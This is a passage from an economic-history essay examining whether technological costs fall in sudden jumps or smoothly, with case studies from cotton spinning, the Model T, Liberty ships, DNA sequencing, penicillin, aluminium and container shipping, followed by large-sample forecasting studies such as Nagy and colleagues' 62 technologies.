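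The initial jump almost disappears in Maw and colleagues' figures for the whole industry, which give the weight of yarn per worker per year and include the people who prepared the cotton as well as the spinners.

| Date | Pounds of yarn per worker per year | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, 1760s | 94 | |
| Late 1780s | 223 | 3.8% |
| 1817 | 894 | 4.9% |
| 1850 | 2,919 | 3.7% |

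These figures ignore the fineness of the yarn, and the one for the 1780s counts each child as half a worker. Even so, they show no faster growth in the period of the famous inventions than in the first half of the nineteenth century. The machines took time to spread, and preparing cotton by hand initially took almost as much labour as spinning it on a jenny. Contemporary estimates put the number of mule spindles in Britain at 50,000 in 1787, 700,000 in 1789 and 4.2 million in 1811. Across the industry, the curve for spinning seems to have one large change of slope in the 1760s, followed by some 85 years of fairly steady growth.

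### What happened to the price of cloth

The price of coarse yarn hardly changed after the first machines came into use. In C. Knick Harley's series, which Munro also reproduces, a pound cost 33 pence in both 1769 and the late 1780s. The price of medium yarn fell by about 5% a year after inflation from the early 1780s to the mid-1820s, with no obvious sudden drop.

Very fine yarn is the exception. Its real price fell by 85% between the late 1780s and the late 1790s, or 17% a year, and then by 5% a year over the next 15 years. This slowdown is large enough for a fast S-curve, but the series has no prices from before the mule, so we can't tell how fast the price was changing before then. One would expect such a fall when a luxury import gets a domestic competitor whose machines double in size.

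Harley's prices also make it possible to split the cost of a standard piece of cloth among raw cotton, spinning and weaving. The amounts are in inflation-adjusted shillings, and the spinning and weaving figures include profits.

| Part of the price | 1782–85 | 1826–30 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 11.4 | 2.8 | 75% |
| Spinning | 31.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Weaving | 6.1 | 4.5 | 26% |
| Whole cloth | 49.0 | 9.8 | 80% |

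The spinning part of the price of cloth fell by 8% a year until about 1813 and then almost stopped falling. The fall lasted thirty years, which is too long for a fast S-curve, but it clearly ended in a plateau. The plateau mattered much less by then, because spinning had shrunk from 64% of the price of cloth to about a quarter. Even free spinning could have lowered the price by at most another quarter.

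### Whitney's cotton gin

The second-largest saving came from raw cotton, and the usual explanation is Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. A gin separates cotton fibres from the seeds. Earlier gins pinched the fibres off between rollers, while Whitney's pulled them through a metal grate with wire teeth. Munro credits Whitney's gin with the growth of American cotton exports from 500,000 pounds in 1793 to 120 million in 1820, and with making slavery highly profitable again.

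AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, a moderate discontinuity. The range is wide because the surviving output figures seem to describe improved copies, which other mechanics built almost immediately. An improved gin from two years later was 23 years ahead of the previous record. If Whitney's original design accounted for half the progress since that record, it was 13 years ahead, and the improved version does not count as a separate discontinuity.

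Two older machines, the foot-powered gin of 1747 and Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin of 1788, appear to be far larger jumps, each more than 1,000 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts doubts these numbers because the records are sparse and mostly second-hand, so the apparent jumps may only reflect gaps in the data. Historians have done little to fill those gaps, and according to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a 2026 conference abstract, very few people have seriously studied the gin itself.

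A jump in output per person would in any case overstate the cost saving. Whitney's gin damaged the fibres, and textile makers complained about the quality. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some growers still used foot gins in the 1860s. American cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards. Harley's price series shows no apparent jump either. The raw cotton in a piece of cloth cost slightly more in the late 1790s than ten years earlier, and only then began a long decline of almost 5% a year. Growing British demand may have hidden an early fall in production costs.

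### The Model T

Ford's moving assembly line is the most famous sudden improvement in manufacturing. Until the summer of 1913, workers at Ford's Highland Park factory near Detroit assembled each Model T chassis in one place, and others carried the parts to them. Then Ford's engineers began to pull the chassis past the workers, each of whom did one small job. David Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) describes the engineers' experiments.

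| Date | Method | Labour per chassis |
|---|---|---|
| August 1913 | Chassis stays in one place | 12 hours 28 minutes |
| Autumn 1913 | Rope and winch pull the chassis past piles of parts | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| December 1913 | Longer line, smaller jobs | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| April 1914 | Chain-driven line | 1 hour 33 minutes |

Labour per chassis fell by 88% in about eight months. The car's price was falling by 13% a year, and at that rate the same improvement would have taken 15 years. Chassis assembly was therefore about 14 years ahead of that trend, a moderate discontinuity.

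The price of a Model T fell at about the same rate before and after Ford introduced the moving assembly line. A touring car cost $950 in 1909, $550 in 1913 and $360 in 1916, not adjusted for inflation. The price fell by 12.8% a year before the moving line and 13.2% a year after it. In 1914 it fell by 11%, less than in 1910, 1911 or 1912.

Abernathy and Wayne (1974), in *Limits of the Learning Curve*, fitted Wright's law to the price of the Model T and found that it fell by about 15% with each doubling of cumulative production from 1909 to 1923. Ford's cumulative output doubled between six and seven times from 1909 to 1916, so this rate predicts a fall of 62% to 68% over those years. The actual fall was 62%. Henry Ford set some of these prices low to sell more cars and then pushed the factory to cut costs to match, so prices may well have fallen more smoothly than costs. But he couldn't have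 kept cutting prices for years unless costs had also fallen.

Some of the cost reductions came long before the moving assembly line. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* describes how Ford made an earlier car, the Model N, in 1906. The company already used precise machine tools to make interchangeable parts, and it had placed the machines in the order of the work so that parts didn't have to travel far. A light, strong steel that was easy to machine also helped.

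The Model T's price stopped falling in the mid-1920s, when a touring car cost about $290. Abernathy and Wayne argue that Ford's pursuit of lower costs had made the company inflexible. It had built its factories around one design, so it could not easily change when buyers began to prefer closed, more comfortable cars. In 1927 Ford stopped making the Model T and closed its main assembly lines for months to prepare for the Model A. The plateau was in one company's model, not in cars generally.

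### Why a jump in one step barely shows in the total

The moving line saved about 10.9 hours of work per chassis. Before January 1914, a Ford worker typically started at $2.34 for a nine-hour day, or 26 cents an hour. The saving was therefore worth about

$$10.9 \times \$0.26 \approx \$2.80$$

on a car that sold for $550, or half a percent. Ford then more than doubled its basic pay to $5 for an eight-hour day. At that wage, the hours saved were worth almost $7, which is still less than 1.5% of the price.

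If a step makes up a share $s$ of total cost and its own cost falls by a fraction $f$, the total falls by $s \times f$. If a step that accounts for 5% of the cost suddenly becomes 88% cheaper, the total falls by only 4.4%. A single improvement can halve the total only if it affects at least half of all costs.

Chassis assembly was only one of many steps that Ford's engineers reorganised. They had started with the magneto, which produces the spark, in the spring of 1913, and went on to engines and axles. Suppose a product requires 100 steps that each account for 1% of the total cost, and each year engineers make eight of them 88% cheaper. Total cost then falls by about 7% in the first year, in reductions so small that hardly anyone would notice them on a graph. The product gets cheaper smoothly even though the cost of each improved step drops abruptly.

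This argument depends on the jumps coming at different times. If one invention improves most of the steps at once, the total can jump as well.

The same arithmetic can also produce a plateau even when the technology keeps improving at a steady rate. Suppose a product costs $100, half for labour and half for materials. The labour cost falls by 20% a year and the materials cost stays the same. Total cost falls by 10% in the first year, but by the eleventh year labour costs about $5 and the total falls by less than 2%.

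*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) splits the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction and operation. The earliest power plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency then rose more than tenfold over 80 years, which lowered the cost of fuel, but it has stayed at 32% to 34% since about 1960. Construction became cheaper until 1970 and then more expensive for 20 years, partly because of pollution controls. The price of coal moved up and down without a long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that coal prices set a fluctuating floor on the cost of electricity. Even if plants became cheaper to build again, that cost would fall only until it approached the cost of the coal.

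### Aircraft and the learning curve

The engineer Theodore Wright reported in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the study behind Wright's law, that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. The cost of materials fell more slowly.

A learning rate of 20% became a standard planning figure in the industry. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains that assembling an aircraft takes a great deal of manual work, and people get faster with practice, while a machine tool runs at the same speed however many parts it has made. The learning rate again depends on cost shares, so it is 20% with about three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machine work, but only about 10% if the proportions are reversed.

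The curve isn't perfectly smooth even in aircraft production. Hirschmann describes cases where labour per aircraft levelled off or rose at the end of a contract, as experienced workers moved to other production lines. It could also rise mid-contract, when a change of model or site interrupted the work.

It is also unclear who does the learning. Mishina re-examined Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, a wartime B-17 bomber factory whose records had been used in an early statistical study of learning curves. The hours per bomber fell enormously, but he attributes this less to workers repeating the same task than to managers reorganising production as they pushed the plant to ever higher output. If he is right, cumulative production is partly a proxy for other changes in the same years.

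### Liberty ships

The most cited case of large-scale learning is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. They delivered about 2,700 between 1941 and 1945. A yard's early ships each took more than a million hours of labour, and by 1944 the typical figure was around half a million. Rapping (1965), in *Learning and World War II Production Functions*, estimated that output per hour grew by roughly 40% a year, equivalent to hours per ship falling by 29% a year. Robert Lucas made the case famous among economists with his essay *Making a Miracle* (1993), which cites learning rates of 12% to 24% for individual yards.

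Wright's law predicts very fast improvement at first, as with each new generation of memory chips. Consider a yard that finishes four ships a month with a learning rate of 20%. By the end of the first year it has built 48 ships, so its cumulative output has doubled more than five times and hours per ship have fallen by 71%. In the second year, cumulative output doubles only once more, and hours per ship fall by 20%. In the third year, they fall by 12%, although the learning rate hasn't changed.

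Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, showed that learning accounts for only part of the improvement. Earlier researchers lacked good data on equipment and assumed that a yard's capital changed little after it opened. Thompson found investment records in the US National Archives showing that the yards kept adding cranes, buildings and other equipment throughout the programme. Accounting for this investment roughly halved the estimated effect of experience.

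He also found that quality had suffered. Yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, which was much faster, but some of the hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two. Ships built quickly were more likely to crack. The loss of quality explains much less of the gain than investment does, but it means the later ships were not quite the same product as the early ones.

Individual records are even more misleading. The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the start of construction to delivery. In November 1942 a yard in California launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel. That was a publicity stunt for which workers had prepared large sections in advance. A year later, the average ship still took around six weeks.

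We can't really apply the test for a fast S-curve to the Liberty ships, because the design was too new to have an earlier trend and the programme ended with the war, leaving no later rate to compare. Without an earlier trend, we also can't express the largest step in years of earlier progress. The improvement came from a combination of huge government orders, investment, learning and somewhat lower quality. The ships are a fair precedent for very rapid improvement, but they show what happens when an industry starts from almost nothing and receives nearly unlimited demand.

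### Electric motors and the factory

A technology that changes most of a factory's steps at once could abruptly change total cost, and electricity seems the obvious candidate. In nineteenth-century factories, a central steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried power to each machine. Engineers put machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, whether or not that suited the work.

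Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) asked why electrification took some 40 years to make American factories much more productive. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and passed 50% only around 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else.

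The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then be single-storey buildings with the machines in the order of the work, and one breakdown no longer stopped a whole floor. But this required new buildings, and owners had little reason to abandon a usable factory until it wore out or they needed to expand. Maw and colleagues compare this with cotton spinning, where no such stock of old factories slowed adoption, although entrepreneurs still needed time to learn about the machines and raise money for mills.

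The gains finally arrived in the 1920s, when total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5% a year, up from well under 1% a year in the 1910s. David linked roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors. According to the economic historian Alexander Field, growth then slowed to about 2.6% a year from 1929 to 1941.

Manufacturing in the 1920s came closer to a fast S-curve than any other whole sector in the cases so far. Productivity grew far more than three times as fast as in the decade before, but only about twice as fast as in the period after. The earlier rate is hard to interpret because of the First World War, and the later one because many factories ran well below capacity during the Depression. There was no single large jump in the yearly data, because thousands of firms rebuilt their factories at different times. Electricity reached most steps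 in manufacturing, but this took decades.

### Are the gains spread evenly?

Harberger (1998), in *A Vision of the Growth Process*, compared two pictures of productivity growth. In the "yeast" picture, broad causes such as better education raise productivity evenly across industries. In the "mushroom" picture, growth appears suddenly in places nobody could have predicted. Harberger calculated each industry's contribution to total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing and found that the mushroom picture fit better. In a typical period, a minority of industries accounted for all of the net gain, while many others made little progress and some became less productive. The leading industries also tended to change from one period to the next.

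This supports the first commenter on Garfinkel's post, who thought that individual industries grow in bursts. It is also compatible with Christiano's view of steady progress, because the bursts are smaller relative to the total when we add the industries together. Suppose manufacturing consists of 20 industries of equal size, and in each decade one of them improves by 20% a year while the rest stand still. Manufacturing as a whole then improves by only about 1% a year at first. If a different industry leads each decade, the total can grow fairly steadily even though each industry grows in a burst. However, Harberger's periods last several years, so we can't tell from his results whether a leading industry improved gradually or in one jump.

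Manufacturing's dependence on a few leaders shows when they slow down. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing output per hour grew by roughly 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007, then almost stopped growing. After rebounding from the 2008–09 recession, it stayed roughly flat, and in 2024 it was no higher than around 2010. This is a clear plateau, but it didn't follow a fast S-curve, because growth in the preceding decades had been between 2% and 3% a year.

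Much of the earlier growth came from computers and electronics, which are a small part of manufacturing. *Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) found that, excluding this industry, real manufacturing output grew much more slowly in the decade before 2007. When a chip becomes twice as fast at the same price, official statistics count the improvement as more output, so rapid progress in computing raised the figures for the whole sector.

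This contribution shrank as price indexes for processors flattened and production moved to Asia. Byrne and colleagues argue that the official index missed most of the fall in processor prices after 2000. If they are right, some of the stagnation is a measurement error. Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the stagnation, since output per hour has also been weak in many industries that make neither chips nor computers.

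## Four cases of very fast cost decline: DNA sequencing, penicillin, aluminium and cargo handling

Of the industries covered so far, only the California tomato harvest clearly passed the test for a fast S-curve, and that was one task on one crop. DNA sequencing, penicillin, aluminium and ship loading are stronger candidates. The best available figures for each show a cost falling by more than 90% within a few years. The quality of the records varies greatly, from quarterly accounts for sequencing to one company's estimate for one ship.

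### DNA sequencing

A human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, called bases, and sequencing means working out their order. Since 2001 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, has tracked what this costs the large laboratories it funds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the figures up to May 2022.

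Until 2007 the series covered the Sanger method. A machine copies a piece of DNA many times, with each copy stopping at a random letter, and then sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube to read the letters in order. Each tube handles one piece at a time, usually 500 to 600 letters long. The machines that replaced this method fix millions of pieces to a surface and read them all at once, adding letters step by step and recording the whole surface after each step. The most successful ones read only 75 to 150 letters per piece.

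| Period | Cost per genome at start and end | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly gain in genomes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 53% |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2008 | $7.1 million to $343,000 | 95% | about 2,000% |
| Oct 2008 – Oct 2011 | $343,000 to $7,743 | 72% | 254% |
| Oct 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 16% | 19% |
| April – July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 68% in three months | |
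| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 to about $540 | 13% | 15% |

(The last figure comes from the cost per million bases. From May 2016 the printed per-genome column only matches that series if its entries move nine months earlier, so it has probably slipped by three rows.)

From October 2007 to October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by 82% a year, compared with 35% before and 22% after. Taken literally, that fails the test, but a cost already falling by 35% a year can't fall three times as fast, because it would have to drop by 105%. Genomes per dollar are a fairer measure when costs fall this quickly. They grew by 53% a year before the burst, about 450% during it and 29% afterwards, so DNA sequencing passes easily on this measure. The whole record spans just over 20 years.

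The steepest year is less of a jump than it looks. Between October 2007 and October 2008 the cost fell by a factor of 20.9. At the earlier rate, that would have taken

$$\frac{\ln 20.9}{-\ln(1 - 0.347)} \approx 7.1 \text{ years},$$

which puts the cost about six years ahead of trend. If the baseline is the slower decline from 2004 to 2007, the lead is between eight and nine years. AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is ten. To reach it against the full earlier trend, a genome would have had to cost about $66,000 in October 2008, and the laboratories needed another year or so to get there. By October 2011 the cumulative lead was 12 years, but it had taken four years to build up.

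The fall in DNA sequencing costs, probably the most famous sudden cost decline in modern technology, doesn't quite count as a discontinuity, mainly because sequencing was already improving so fast. The same 95% fall would have put an industry that improved by 3% a year about 100 years ahead of trend.

### What changed in 2008, and what the series leaves out

The accounting probably made the switch look more abrupt than it was. NHGRI counted only Sanger machines up to October 2007 and only their successors from January 2008. But the first successors appeared in 2005, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the institute often collected figures on new machines before they went into regular production. A series that included the new machines from the beginning might show costs falling somewhat earlier and more gradually.

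The newer machines also read DNA in shorter pieces, which are harder to put in order, so a laboratory has to read each part of the genome more often. NHGRI assumed that every letter needed six readings with the Sanger method, ten with the machine behind the January 2008 figures and 30 with later machines. The cost of a million raw bases, which leaves out this correction, fell 104-fold in the steepest year, five times as much as the cost of a genome. Measured by raw bases, sequencing was roughly 10 to 14 years ahead of trend, depending on the baseline. But a raw base in a short piece is worth less than one in a long piece, so the genome is the better unit.

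Thirty readings are enough only if the pieces can be compared with a finished human genome. The later figures therefore depend on the expensive work of the Human Genome Project, which completed the first such reference sequence in 2003. Assembling a genome from scratch with the new machines would have cost more than the figures in the series.

NHGRI calculated the cost per genome by multiplying the average cost per base by the number of bases required, even in years when the laboratories were mostly sequencing other species, so the figure can differ from what a project actually spent. In October 2005 the formula gave $13.8 million for a human-sized genome. The dog genome, which is about as large and came out that year, had cost around $30 million because the work was spread over a period when sequencing was more expensive.

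The series includes labour, chemicals, overheads and the machines, whose price is spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of better methods, computing equipment and nearly all analysis of the results. These exclusions stayed roughly the same from the mid-2000s on, so they can't explain the fall in cost, but they matter for what happened in medicine.

Wright's law may explain the burst. Cumulative output at the NHGRI laboratories grew 150-fold between October 2008 and October 2011, and the cost of a raw base fell by about 41% with each doubling, compared with 40% before October 2007 and 39% after October 2011. The exception was the year of the switch, when the cost fell by 84% per doubling. On this view, that year was the only real break. Over the next three years, the cost fell by about as much per doubling as it had before the switch, but output doubled much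 faster.

But falling costs probably caused most of the growth in output, rather than the other way round. NHGRI's sequencing budget fell from $123 million in 2008 to $110 million in 2011, so output grew because each dollar bought more. With a fixed budget, any steady exponential fall in cost produces an apparent learning rate of 50%, even if nobody learns from experience. The steady 40% is therefore weak evidence for learning. The budget figures also make it unlikely that a surge in government orders caused the burst, although such a surge was part of the cause in the Liberty shipyards.

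### Genome prices in 2025 and 2026

The slowdown after 2011 was uneven. Costs fell by two-thirds within a few months in 2015, when the laboratories began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Its chemistry was much the same, and the saving came from running many machines in parallel. This drop put costs about six years ahead of the slow trend since 2011, roughly the same lead as the famous drop in 2008. Costs then hardly changed for three years before falling again.

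For prices after 2022 we have to rely mostly on manufacturers. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) gives around $20,000 for 2010, $1,000 for 2015 and $200 for August 2025. By these figures, the price fell 45% a year in the first five years and 15% a year in the next ten. Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) compares the prices that manufacturers had announced or promised by March 2026, including $150 from Roche, $100 from Element and $80 from Ultima. In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a new set of supplies that it says will lower the price to $60.

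Prices like these hold only if the machine is fully used, and they usually leave out preparing the samples and storing the data. What counts as a genome also varies. Roche's $150 price covers reading both strands of each piece of DNA and comparing them. According to a calculation that Omics! Omics! cites, reading only one strand would cost about $30.

The slowdown doesn't depend on these details. Even if we take Ultima's $60 at face value and compare it with the NHGRI cost of October 2011, the cost fell by 28% a year over 15 years. Genomes per dollar therefore grew by 38% a year, less than a tenth of the growth rate during the burst. Improvement has slowed but hasn't reached a plateau.

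### Why medicine did not change as quickly

A thousandfold fall in the cost of a genome did not quickly transform medicine. Kingsmore, Petrikin and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency medical genomes*, found that genomes were still not widely used, even for diagnosing single-gene diseases and choosing cancer drugs, where the evidence for using them was relatively strong. Many hospitals couldn't offer the test, and few doctors knew how to interpret the results.

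A patient's test also costs far more than the sequencing. McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, reviewed studies published between 2016 and 2024, including seven that added up the costs of each step in a clinical test. They put the cost of a full genome at £2,114 to £4,423 in 2024 prices. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* gives about $3,400, including data storage and clinical interpretation. Illumina's $200 is 6% of that, so even free sequencing would barely reduce the cost of such a test.

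Better machines did reduce the cost of tests, but by less. In a French study that McElwee and colleagues reviewed, the cost of sequencing the protein-coding part of a cancer patient's genome fell from €1,921 in 2015 to €804 in 2018, or 25% a year. Interpretation may be getting cheaper as well. In August 2026, Human Longevity began selling genome sequencing with AI-generated interpretation for $599 (Human Longevity, 2026). However, this product is for the general public, and a hospital diagnosing a sick child needs more than an app can provide.

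Britain's National Health Service now uses whole genomes routinely, but only for some cancers and rare diseases. The effect on new drugs is even harder to see. *Precision Medicine Through Network Language* reports that the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of investment fell about 80-fold between 1950 and 2010. Most of that decline came before sequencing was cheap, so it is poor evidence about the value of cheap genomes. But *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* points out that cheaper sequencing and better computers haven't removed the biological and clinical problems that make so many drug candidates fail.

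### Penicillin

Penicillin went from a laboratory rarity to an ordinary medicine in about three years. According to Time's *20th Century Seer* (1944), American companies made only enough in the winter of 1942 to treat about 50 patients. Manufacturers measured the drug in units of antibacterial strength and usually quoted prices per 100,000 units.

| Date | Price per 100,000 units |
|---|---|
| 1943 | $20 |
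| Spring 1944 | $2.85 to $10 |
| 1946 | $0.55 |
| 1949 | under $0.10 |

The evidence for these prices is thin. *Time* gives the first two. The third is from the USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*, which gives it per dose. A dose was probably about 100,000 units, because the 1943 price per dose is also $20. The 1949 figure appears in many popular histories, usually without a source. None of the prices are adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the fall slightly larger.

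On these figures, the price fell by 70% a year from 1943 to 1946 and by at least 43% a year from 1946 to 1949. It had not levelled off by then, and Time later reported that the bulk price had halved within a few months to less than two cents. As with the Liberty ships, there is no earlier rate to use in the test, because penicillin had no market before 1943, and so the first step can't be expressed in years of progress. The $20 price is also odd, because hardly anyone could buy the drug at any price while the government was reserving it for soldiers and medical trials.

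The fall in cost was real, however, since production changed completely. The first manufacturers grew the mould on the surface of a liquid in flasks, which took a lot of glass and handling to produce very little penicillin. Deep-tank fermentation instead grows the mould throughout a large stirred tank, with air pumped in from below. NDHI's *Medical Innovation* describes a move from one-litre flasks with yields under 1% to 10,000-gallon tanks with yields of 80% to 90%. Government researchers also searched worldwide for better strains of the mould and found the best one on a cantaloupe from a market in Peoria, Illinois, where their laboratory was.

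Wartime spending funded much of this. The US government coordinated the research and shared methods and samples of the strain with private companies. By late 1943, about a dozen large firms were spending some $20 million on new plants, and the army helped them get scarce materials. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and 133,229 billion in 1949. That is nearly 13 doublings of yearly output, and the price fell by about a third with each one. This is steeper than the 20% fall typical of aircraft or memory chips, but penicillin differed from those industries mostly in how quickly its output doubled.

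Even for penicillin, the effect on health was less abrupt than the fall in price. AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which penicillin cures.

### Aluminium

Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but it binds so tightly to oxygen that nobody isolated it until the 1820s. In the 1850s the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville produced it commercially by reacting aluminium chloride with sodium. Sodium was expensive, so aluminium remained a metal for jewellery and showpieces. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and separate out the metal with an electric current. Smelters still use this method, called the Hall–Héroult process.

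The usual American prices for aluminium are as follows. The prices before 1900 are scattered quotations, mostly repeated from one history to the next. Those for the mid-1880s range from about $8 to $16.

| Year | Price per pound | Yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | $545 | |
| 1859 | $17 | 39% |
| 1886 | about $12 | 1% |
| 1893 | $0.78 | 32% |
| 1900 | $0.33 | 12% |
| 2000 | $0.75 | about 2% after inflation |

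The price of aluminium fell by 23% a year from 1886 to 1900, far more than three times the rate in the decades before and the century after. Aluminium passes the test, although this 14-year burst takes up most of the 20-year window. After 1900 the price fell slowly, the closest any of the four cases comes to a lasting plateau.

The size of the jump is much less certain. Measured against the 1% annual decline from 1859 to 1886, the price in 1893 was about 200 years ahead of trend. If aluminium cost $8 in 1886 instead of $12, the lead is only about 75 years. Aluminium had two fast S-curves, one for each process, so a baseline that starts in 1852 includes the equally steep fall that followed Deville's process and reduces the lead to 17 years.

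Electrolysis was only one reason aluminium became cheaper to make. In the same years, Hamilton Castner found a cheaper way to make sodium, which lowered the cost of the old process just before it became obsolete. Carl Josef Bayer patented a cheaper way to purify aluminium oxide in 1888, and better generators and hydroelectric plants reduced the price of electricity. A single company controlled American production, so its prices may have moved differently from its costs.

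Later progress was slow partly because making aluminium takes a lot of energy. Engineers have probably cut energy use only about threefold in a century, to around 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and even a perfect smelter would need about 6. Electricity is still one of the largest costs.

### Cargo handling

Until the 1950s, gangs of dockworkers loaded most goods one crate, sack or barrel at a time. Then Malcom McLean, who owned an American trucking company, put goods into large metal boxes that a crane could lift straight from a truck onto a ship. His first container ship, the *Ideal-X*, sailed from Newark to Houston in April 1956 with 58 boxes.

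Marc Levinson's history of the container, *The Box* (2006), gives the best-known cost comparison. Loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton in 1956. Experts working for McLean, the container's inventor, put the cost for the *Ideal-X* at 15.8 cents a ton, a saving of 97%. This estimate comes from McLean's own company and is for a single ship. It covers only loading, not the cost of buying containers, cranes and trucks or of packing the boxes elsewhere.

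Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2016), in *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade*, report labour figures that support the same conclusion. Dockworkers moved 1.7 tons per worker-hour in 1965, before containers, and 30 tons around 1970, with containers. This 18-fold rise was about 280 years ahead of trend if productivity had previously grown by 1% a year, or around 90 years ahead if it had grown by 3%. Improvement was slow afterwards. A crane that began work in California in 1959 could lift about 20 containers an hour, and a modern one usually lifts 25 to 35.

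For a dock that converted, this is a fast S-curve with a jump in the middle. But the two labour figures compare an old method with a new one and don't describe the average port, which had to handle both kinds of cargo for years. Suppose a port moves half its cargo in containers, at 30 tons per worker-hour, and the rest by hand at 1.7. A hundred tons then take

$$\frac{50}{1.7} + \frac{50}{30} \approx 31 \text{ hours},$$

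so the average is only 3.2 tons an hour. Containers have to carry 90% of the cargo before the average reaches 11 tons. If that takes 15 years, productivity grows by about 13% a year, which could still pass the test but is nothing like an 18-fold leap in five years.

The real transition took at least that long. Regular container services across the Atlantic only began in 1966, ten years after the *Ideal-X*. Around 1% of countries had container ports that year, and nearly 90% had them by 1983. Shipping companies first had to agree on standard box sizes, ports needed deep berths and a lot of open land, and dockworkers' unions negotiated for years over the jobs that would disappear. Some old ports never converted. London's upstream docks closed one after another from the late 1960s, while traffic moved downriver to Tilbury or up the coast to Felixstowe.

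Total shipping costs changed even less. Levinson describes a government-sponsored study of one voyage from Brooklyn to Germany in 1954, in which cargo handling at both ends made up 37% of the total cost. A 97% saving on that share would lower the total by at most 36%, before counting the cost of the new equipment. *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* (Hummels, 2007) found no sudden drop in real ocean freight rates as containers spread. The sharp rise in oil prices in the 1970s probably hid some of the saving.

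### Conditions the four cases share

All four fast cost declines began when a new process replaced an old one. Penicillin, for example, reached ten cents a dose because producers replaced flasks rather than improving them. But many industries have adopted new processes without such a fast decline, and the size of the improvement seems to matter most. Early hybrid maize was only slightly better than the seed it replaced, so even Iowa's rapid switch barely affected the yield trend. By contrast, the new sequencing machines and the container improved on the old methods by a factor of ten or more within a few years.

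Apart from cargo handling, the industries were also small, young, or both. NHGRI was funding only three large sequencing centres in 2008, so a handful of managers could replace nearly all the relevant machines within months. At $20 per 100,000 units, all the penicillin made in America in 1943 was worth about $4 million. The world produced perhaps 15 tonnes of aluminium a year in the mid-1880s. An industry of that size has little old equipment to write off and can double its output many times in a few years. Cargo handling was old and enormous, and took about two decades to convert, much as factories took decades to adopt electric motors.

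In each case, the new process also cut a cost that could fall very low. DNA, mould and aluminium ore are all cheap, and most of the expense lay in processing them. The wage bill for moving a ton of cargo could fall almost to zero. Coal-fired electricity is different, because even a well-run plant has to buy coal. After the new processes cut these costs, others dominated, such as electricity for aluminium, fuel for shipping and a specialist's time for a genome test. The tomato harvester had a similar effect on a smaller scale, removing most of the picking but leaving the canneries' costs unchanged.

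These conditions seem to make a very fast cost decline possible, but we can't infer from four cases how often they lead to one. Sequencing, penicillin, aluminium and containers are famous because their costs collapsed. Few historians would have had reason to write about an equally promising process in an equally small industry if it had produced only a modest saving.

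## What large samples of technologies show

The cases so far were all chosen as models of steady progress or as famous collapses in cost. They prove that fast S-curves exist, but we can't tell from them how common such curves are. To estimate that, we need many technologies that were not chosen for the shape of their curves. Researchers have assembled several large collections, though none is a random sample.

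### Sixty-two technologies and six formulas

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. They included every series they could find that used the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. The series cover 10 to 39 years.

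Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data up to that point, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what had happened. The first three formulas were the generalised Moore's law, Wright's law and Wright's law with a one-year lag. A fourth used only annual production, which assumes that economies of scale explain all the progress. The other two combined these ideas. One of them, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well, but its extra parameter had mostly fitted noise, and it forecast so badly that they dropped it.

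Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The two laws nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond and colleagues later worked out that Wright's law should forecast clearly better only when the growth of production fluctuates a lot, because steady growth makes it hard to estimate how strongly cost responds to experience.

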